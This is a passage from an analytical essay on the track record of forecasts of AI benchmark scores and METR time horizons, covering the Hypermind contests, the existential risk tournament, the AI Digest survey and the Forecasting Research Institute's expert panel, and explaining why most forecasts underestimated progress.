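The slowdown in METR's trial is also easy to explain after the fact. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for it and found evidence for five. For example, the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their large, complicated projects very well, and the AI tools were often unreliable. But the experts had read about the developers' experience and the size of the projects, and still forecast that AI would save a lot of time.

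Pre-registered forecasts put predictions on record before the forecasters know the outcome, so nobody has to rely on memory. Researchers first write down the exact question, including how they will measure the outcome. METR, for instance, asked for the ratio between average working time without AI and with it, which left little room to reinterpret a forecast later. The researchers then store each forecast with its date and publish the forecasts alongside the result.

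Collecting predictions before publication guards against hindsight bias even if the research team already knows the result, provided that the forecasters don't. To avoid selecting for surprising results, the team must also commit to collecting forecasts before seeing its data, and publish them even if everyone was right. The replication markets came closer to this because traders priced every finding in a market, including those that turned out as expected.

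In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare this forecast with their later self-reports, but not with a separate measure of productivity. If people overestimate the benefits of AI by the same amount each time, their forecasts could look accurate even though their productivity had risen much less.

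## What score will models reach by a given date?

METR could check its respondents' forecast for 2027 only against their own later reports. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check because anyone can look up the best published result when the forecast date arrives. Several groups have collected such forecasts since 2021, and many of the dates have passed.

The state of the art is the best score reported so far, so a single lab can raise it. To predict it, a forecaster has to judge how good the best model will be and whether a lab will test that model on the benchmark, follow the benchmark's rules and publish before the deadline.

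### A contest in 2021

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts on four benchmarks. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate predictions, and probably few were machine learning researchers. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, and forecasters gave a probability distribution over the best score on 30 June in each of the next four years.

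| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Maths contest problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |

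When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to nearly double within a year, but it rose sevenfold. They had expected just over 50% in June 2025, so models reached that level three years early. The forecasters had put almost no probability on the MATH and MMLU results. The other two results were within the range they had considered plausible.

The size of the MATH error depended on when Google released Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%. It came out on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. The day before, the best score was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A slightly later release would have reduced the error only for 2022, because the forecasts for 2023 and 2024 were also far below Minerva's score.

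Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be, which may have made some forecasters look more confident than they were. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, thought the limit might explain why the MMLU result fell outside his range, but not why the MATH result did. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, without this limit, from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. Samotsvety gave a roughly three in four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be below 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022.

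No group of machine learning researchers made comparable formal forecasts. Steinhardt thought the typical researcher would have done even worse. He had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he considered himself more optimistic about AI progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. These are anecdotes, though, and researchers talking casually about a benchmark have less reason to think carefully than forecasters who might win money.

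### Steinhardt's own forecasts

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts on 17 July 2022, giving probability distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores on 30 June 2023. The MATH score reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. He had expected slightly more progress on MATH than occurred, and slightly less on MMLU, where the result was at his 66th percentile.

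These are good results, but there are only two. A well-calibrated forecaster's results are equally likely to fall at any percentile, so a result should land between the 34th and 66th about a third of the time, and two in a row should do so about one time in ten. Steinhardt may have been a little lucky, or his ranges may have been wider than necessary. Percentiles alone can't show which, because a very wide range around the right answer also puts results near the middle.

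On the same day, the crowd forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, was very similar to Steinhardt's. Steinhardt judged that it did slightly better because it was more optimistic about MMLU. Hypermind ran its contest again, with forecasts due in mid-August. Its forecasters had an extra month and could read Steinhardt's published predictions, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing techniques would already have reached 74.2%. On MATH, their range was narrower than Steinhardt's and contained the result.

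Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, and it was mostly right, which is better evidence of his skill than the two percentiles alone. He had listed several ways MATH scores might improve and thought that together they could easily add 14 points. Scores rose by about 19 points, mostly for reasons on his list, such as a larger model and better methods of step-by-step reasoning. He had overlooked that larger models are usually trained on more data. He had also assumed that the next record would build on everything in the last one, but the new model had much less specialised maths training than Minerva.

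The benchmark's rules also affected the result. The forecasts excluded models that used a calculator or ran code, because many contest problems become easy if a program can try every possible answer. Within weeks of the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3%, almost 15 points above the official record. A forecaster who correctly predicted how good models would be at maths could still have got the score wrong by misreading the rules.

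### Specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity had a much larger group of forecasters, with 169 participants answering 172 questions between June and October. Superforecasters and specialists tried to persuade one another, and everyone could revise their answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

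Participants underestimated AI progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* explains. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long texts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025.

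| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the Olympiad forecast is scored as a yes-or-no prediction, the experts have a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so both groups did very badly, and the gap between them is small by comparison.

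The benchmark forecasts were more reasonable, at least among the experts. If each figure in the table is the probability a group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions. If the four outcomes were independent, such a forecaster would average as low as the experts' 24.6% about one time in 25, and as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about one time in 1,000. But better language models raised the scores on all four benchmarks, so the table is closer to one surprise than to four. This makes the superforecasters' record look less bad and the experts' record quite ordinary.

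The superforecasters erred partly because they didn't know the latest results. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, only about five points above the score Minerva had just achieved. They raised their forecasts later, after some participants pointed to the Minerva result. The AI specialists' median for 2024 was 80%.

Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

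The experts' better forecasts about AI did not make them more accurate overall, partly because they were also more optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own field, as cancer researchers were about replications. If so, AI specialists did better than superforecasters because optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate for AI.

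Individual participants failed to beat the "no change" and trend rules. This result needs careful interpretation because, as the Forecasting Research Institute explains, many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecasts did better, but there is only weak evidence that they beat "no change" and none that they beat the trend. On the AI benchmarks, however, participants expected scores to rise and scores rose even more, so a forecast of "no change" would have been further off than theirs.

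### A survey about 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 to predict what would happen by the end of 2025. It recruited 421 respondents, mainly through the social network X and its newsletter. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it. Most respondents followed AI closely, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

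Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. Where OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score while the survey was open, the table gives the higher score in brackets.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
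| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard maths problems | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. RE-Bench scores are scaled so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1.

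On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the forecasts were off by about 10 points on average. Predicting no change from the best scores after o3 would have been off by about 30, so the respondents predicted much of the progress. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where predicting no change would have been off by 9 points, nearly as accurate as the forecast. In Epoch AI's tests, 87% of the SWE-bench Verified problems had been solved by at least one model, so the 88% forecast was not absurd, but no single model had solved that many.

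The median FrontierMath forecast almost exactly matched the final score because two groups of respondents made sizeable errors in opposite directions. Respondents who answered before the o3 announcement had a median about 30 points below the final score, while those who answered afterwards had a median about 10 points above it. About a third of the ranked respondents had answered before the announcement. If that share had been much larger or smaller, the overall median would have been further from the final score.

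Others also expected too much after o3. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey wrote in May 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) shows a median forecast of 65.7%, with half of the distribution between 52% and 78.5%. The actual score, 40.7%, was well below that range. Only 15 people contributed to the forecast, but it shows that forecasts of AI benchmarks can be too high as well as too low.

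Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 111 and 149 people gave a usable range for each question.

| Question | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Public concern about AI | 73.0% |
| Revenue of AI companies | 57.7% |

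Across the five benchmarks, people's ranges contained the result 81% of the time, almost exactly as often as they should have. That is much better than many experts manage. The OSWorld figure may be too high, because Epoch AI raised the official result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. More importantly, there were only five results, all from the same year. The ranges were sensible for that year's progress, but if progress had been faster or slower, many people's ranges would have missed the result on every benchmark.

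Some of the scores were hard to measure. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web, so scores from the start and end of the year are not strictly comparable. The RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have done better. For FrontierMath, the 24% shown to respondents came from OpenAI's own tests, while the final result came from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%, so respondents started from a figure that was too high by the standard the survey finally used.

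The respondents were less accurate about AI's effects outside benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time. Three related decisions by one company are too few to say much about the forecasters' skill, but they suggest that people who can predict benchmark scores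 may not be able to predict what happens as a result.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most ambitious record, which is still growing, comes from an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in June 2025. The 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The computer scientists and industry members, the groups most likely to include machine learning researchers, make up fewer than half of the experts. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

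The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explain their answers in writing. For many questions, they give a median forecast and the scores they think have a 25% and a 75% chance of being too high. This makes it possible to separate two reasons why a group's forecasts are spread out:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts

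*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 49% of the total spread in its forecasts came from individual forecasters' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement among them. A median doesn't show this spread, so the panel's headline forecasts are best read as the middle of a wide range.

In 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 75% by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of at least 90%. Models reached 94% in September 2026, more than four years before the forecast date.

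Several panel members mentioned the benchmark's hardest problems, known as Tier 4, as a reason for caution, though the panel's forecast did not cover them. At the time, models could solve fewer than 10% of these problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 98%.

However, the problems had changed by then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tiers 1–3, which the panel was forecasting, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the original 300 problems and removed 5. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 57% on the old version. Many of the errors were probably less serious, but they may have lowered scores in 2025, which would make the rise from about 40% to 94% look faster than it was. Even so, a model has to solve nearly all of the corrected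 problems to score 94%, and most of the panel did not expect that by 2030.

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. According to its report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025. The two figures may come from different sets of problems, since the benchmark adds new ones regularly, but both are far above the 14% forecast for 2026.

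This miss is weaker evidence than it seems because the test is so small. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the hard set had only 15 problems. The four leading models had solved one each when the panel made its forecasts, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. A score of 5 out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

Luck also raises record scores on small tests. A model that can solve 14% of such problems in the long run will get five or more out of 15 right about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test and their luck was unrelated, there would be a 39% chance that at least one scored that high. The question counted the best score so far, so a later, lower score could not cancel out a lucky one. Forecasters should probably have allowed for this, but few are likely to have done so.

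The institute doesn't appear to have published an accuracy report for the panel as a whole. It comes closest in a comment on LiveCodeBench Pro, where it writes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress and compares this with the 2022 tournament. Todd scored five of his own forecasts, which is a partial substitute. Three results fell within his ranges, but his forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were far too low. He had predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters or the public. But he chose which forecasts to review, and he is one person out of 339.

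### Did knowledge of the field help?

Comparing the panel's experts with one another shows little sign that machine learning researchers have a special ability to predict benchmark scores. The institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on each question about AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. In METR's trial, too, economists and machine learning experts gave almost the same forecast. The groups may be drawing on the same public information, such as published scores and widely discussed charts.

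This comparison is between groups' predictions, so it can't show that their members are equally skilled. A group of computer scientists could include several excellent forecasters whose accuracy isn't visible in the group's median.

Some results suggest that experience in forecasting AI does help. AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about the future of AI, had staff take part in the AI Digest survey. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, among the staff who chose to share their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third. These people had thought about the survey's questions for years, and they did especially well on Cybench, where most respondents' forecasts were too low.

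The project's staff expect very fast progress, so they may have done well only because 2025 was a fast year, although their worst results came from predicting too much progress, on SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and on RE-Bench for Larsen and Kokotajlo. Among all respondents, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but scored about the same. They averaged −0.014 on the five benchmarks, compared with +0.059 for those who expected it later, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Higher scores are better, and scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2.

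Access to unpublished results can also make forecasters look skilled. One participant in both the 2022 tournament and the Hypermind contest skipped the MMLU questions because they already knew GPT-4's score, months before OpenAI announced it. Researchers at leading labs often know such results, and many must keep them confidential. Honest insiders will therefore stay out of the forecast, but any less scrupulous ones who take part will seem unusually good at forecasting.

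How forecasts are collected may affect their accuracy more than who makes them. Steinhardt became more optimistic about experts after the 2023 results, because those who made formal forecasts had done well. The poor predictions he remembered from 2021 came from hallway conversations, while the later ones were written down as numbers, often with a small reward for accuracy. He also suspected that experts who volunteer a forecast are more likely to be right than those who don't. The panel can eventually test that suspicion, since its members agreed to forecast before they saw the questions. The institute plans to survey them until 2028 to learn who was most accurate on questions like LiveCodeBench Pro and what those people believe about other topics.

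## Why benchmark forecasts have mostly been too low

Different people forecast progress on MATH, MMLU, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro in different years, and most expected too little. There are at least four plausible explanations. Forecasters may have measured progress on the wrong scale, extrapolated from the wrong period of past data, not accounted for new training methods, or overlooked that a record is the best of many attempts. Each explanation fits some of the misses better than others, and some forecasts were too high.

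### Straight lines and log-odds

Todd says his forecast of 32% on FrontierMath was too low partly because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. On a linear scale, the first rise looks no bigger than one from 10% to 12%.

Log-odds express this in numbers. For a score *p*, written as a fraction:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, and going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. Each percentage point also adds more near the top of the scale, where going from 90% to 99% adds slightly more than going from 50% to 90%.

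Steady progress should look straight on this scale. If all the problems in a benchmark are equally hard, and each improvement in a model multiplies its odds of solving any of them by the same factor, the model's log-odds rise in a straight line. Its score rises slowly near zero, quickly through the middle and slowly again near 100%. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, so this is only an approximation.

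FrontierMath shows how much the scale can matter. In late 2024 the best score was 2% before OpenAI announced o3 and 24% after. A year later it was 40.7%. The table extends that year's gain for another year and for the nine months to September 2026, when models had reached 94%. The third row uses the 18.7% that o3 scored in Epoch AI's own tests.

| Starting score, late 2024 | Straight line, end of 2026 | Log-odds, end of 2026 | Straight line, September 2026 | Log-odds, September 2026 |
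|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 96% | 70% | 91% |
| 24% | 57% | 60% | 53% | 55% |
| 18.7% | 63% | 67% | 57% | 61% |

Only the log-odds forecast from the 2% start comes close. The choice of starting point mattered more than the choice of scale. Switching to log-odds adds 17 points to the year-end forecast from 2% and 3 points to the one from 24%, while starting from 2% instead of 24% adds 36 points on the log-odds scale. Nearly four-fifths of the log-odds gain between 2% and 40.7% came with the o3 announcement. A forecaster therefore had to assume either that something as important as o3 would happen again, by starting from 2%, or that it wouldn't, by starting from 24%.

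Log-odds reasoning can also make forecasts too high. According to Epoch AI, some respondents to the AI Digest survey argued that scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified had reached the steep part of the curve and would soon approach their ceiling. This argument helped push the median forecast about 7 points too high. The miss looks more serious in log-odds, with the scores after o3 as the starting point.

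| Benchmark | Forecast gain in log-odds | Actual gain in log-odds | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 1.11 | 2.14 | 20 too low |
| OSWorld | 1.53 | 2.10 | 13 too low |
| FrontierMath | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.06 | 0.51 | 7 too high |

Measured in log-odds, the forecast error on SWE-bench Verified was as large as the one on OSWorld. Actual gains in the same year differed fourfold between benchmarks, so a forecaster can't apply one benchmark's rate of progress to another. A new benchmark also has few past results to extrapolate from.

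The log-odds formula also assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. Epoch AI thinks that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified's problems may contain errors. If so, the highest achievable score is below 100%, and an extrapolation towards 100% will eventually be too high.

The largest miss in the survey was on Cybench, and scale doesn't explain it. Some of the respondents who explained their forecasts didn't extrapolate and said only that the benchmark looked hard. Others expected labs to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

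### Whether the FrontierMath scores are comparable

The 40.7% figure dates from before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026, and the 94% figure from afterwards. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the corrected version were higher across the board, although models ranked in a similar order. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the corrected version in June, with 87% on Tiers 1–3.

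The extrapolations depend on how many of the benchmark's flaws caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. If half of these 128 flawed problems had this effect, and they were spread evenly over the problems that models could solve, the scores of 24% and 40.7% would have been about 31% and 52% on sound problems. Another year of growth at the same log-odds rate would then have given 72% instead of 60%. If all 128 had this effect, the scores would have been 42% and 71%, and the forecast would have been 89%.

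The benchmark's errors could explain anywhere from a little to most of the gap between the 60% forecast and the 94% result. They are a weaker explanation for why Todd's 32% forecast was too low, because models had already scored above 32% on the flawed version by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems. That is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's scores, but it can't explain the general rise, since Anthropic's model reached 87% without that access.

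### Which stretch of the past to extend

The clearest evidence on trend choice comes from METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating success to the human time. The curve is another log-odds line:

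ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × ln(h / t)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* hours, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 2/3 and *h* is 12 hours, the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take people 1.5 hours, so its 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. The two are easy to confuse.

Horizons have grown exponentially, so forecasters usually describe them by their doubling time, though estimates of it depend on the period. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with more long tasks, gave 196 days for the whole period. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about that update, calculated that horizons had been growing tenfold a year,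 which means doubling every 110 days, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

These differences are large when compounded. At the start of 2026, the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Horizon a year later, starting from 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 17 hours |
| 196 days | Whole period, as of January 2026 | 18 hours |
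| 185 days | 2024 | 20 hours |
| 135 days | 2025 to August | 33 hours |
| 110 days | Recent trend, as of early 2026 | 50 hours |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January, when the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Todd also set many of his early forecasts about halfway between the slow and fast trends.

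If each trend has a 50% chance of continuing, a forecast in the middle is defensible because it limits the size of the error. But it will be wrong whichever trend continues, and the fast one did, so the middle forecast was too low. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, which matches the fast trend.

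The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts roughly followed the slow trend. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. When it opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by 31 December means doubling about every 216 days, close to the oldest and slowest estimate. Doubling every 110 days would give about 7.5 hours.

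On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This result exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly matched the experts'. Todd had predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he considered his forecast on track.

The experts' longer forecast is harder to understand. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, but getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only about 1.2 doublings. At the rate implied by their forecast for 2026, models would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts may have expected that progress would slow sharply or that METR would stop measuring. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037.

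Caution about the fast trend was reasonable in early 2025, partly because there was little data. Another reason is that raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for models.

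The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, so they had recently crossed the easy stretch, which may explain some of their apparent acceleration. Forecasters therefore had good reason to expect a slowdown. But horizons kept growing just as fast on the harder stretch, which suggests that the underlying progress sped up.

### New training methods

A forecaster who extends a trend will miss the effect of a new method, because the trend describes what past methods achieved. The main new method since 2024 has been large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, notes that the method has driven gains in coding and maths, where a computer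 can check the answers. It is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

This could help explain why forecasts have been worse for benchmarks than for many other things. A benchmark needs answers that can be scored quickly, and those are also the easiest answers to use for reinforcement learning. FrontierMath is an especially clear example because every answer is a short piece of code that a computer checks.

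But forecasters who allowed for the method didn't always do better. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought 50% horizons of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Labs had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, yet Greenblatt saw no very large jumps and estimated that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. METR measured a horizon above eight hours about six months later, so the error was mainly in the timing.

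Predicting when gains from a new method will slow is just as difficult. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of the computing budget and labs could no longer scale it up so quickly. By November 2026, the doubling time showed no sign of lengthening.

AI systems that help with AI research may be a second source of acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic that found capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Anthropic redacted parts of the study. If the estimate is right, someone who perfectly extrapolated the trend up to October 2025 would have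 forecast only about half of the progress that followed.

Neither development explains the earlier misses. The forecasters who expected 12.7% on MATH in 2022 were wrong before labs used reinforcement learning in this way and before AI could do much research. Their mistake looks more like the one Todd describes, since they expected a low score to rise by only about 6 points.

### The best of many attempts

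Luck and repeated attempts push record scores up. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports the model's best score across effort settings, which limit how long it reasons. That score is always at least as high as the score at any one of those settings chosen in advance.

Luck can explain little of the 62-point gap between Todd's FrontierMath forecast and the result. Tiers 1–3 contain nearly 300 problems, so the score of a model that solves 40% of such problems in the long run will typically vary by about 3 points. If ten equally good models took the test and their luck was unrelated, the best would score about 44% or 45% on average, only 4 or 5 points above its long-run rate. Luck could account for much more of the error on LiveCodeBench Pro's 15 hard problems.

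Past records were also the best of many attempts, so extending the trend in those records already allows for this effect, unless the number of attempts is growing. Forecasters go wrong if they instead estimate how much a typical current model will improve, because the record will be set by whichever model turns out best.

Repeated attempts can still help predict the next year's scores, because a model's successor may always solve problems that the model solves only occasionally. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times to see which problems it could solve at least once. Earlier evidence suggested that the share of problems solved at least once grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of runs, which would mean that a model could solve any benchmark with enough tries. The experiment instead suggested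 that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach, although the flawed problems in the old version would have lowered that figure.

Records can also understate what models can do. METR warns that its page is not a complete record of the most capable models, since each evaluation takes at least a week or two and it sometimes skips a release. In May 2026, it had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The longest published horizon therefore depends partly on which models METR has had time to evaluate, and forecasts of it have to account for that.

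### When the measure changes

Cotra's January forecast looked too low after about five weeks. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record holder, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model was near the limit of what the test could measure. Of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

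By March, Cotra, who now works at METR, no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it, but doubted METR could build enough similar tasks to do so. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

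In November, METR published results on a new set of tasks, many of which would take people far longer than the old ones. Public models reached up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers. That is close to the 24-hour median that Cotra had abandoned as too low, and far below the 100 hours she replaced it with. Another six weeks of growth at the November rate would bring it to about 35 hours, still within her original range.

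The January forecast was not necessarily better, because Cotra was forecasting performance on the old tasks, which METR designed to be self-contained and well specified. The new set also includes more open-ended work. Cotra had noted in March that agents already seemed to have horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified projects, such as writing a compiler, so an agent's time horizon can differ severalfold depending on how clearly the tasks are defined.

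Models did even worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even with a fixed set of tasks, a horizon in hours is hard to forecast because it depends on uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take people. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in its January set, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between workers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 24-hour horizon could be anywhere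 from about 10 to 55 hours. That range is wider than the one between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles.

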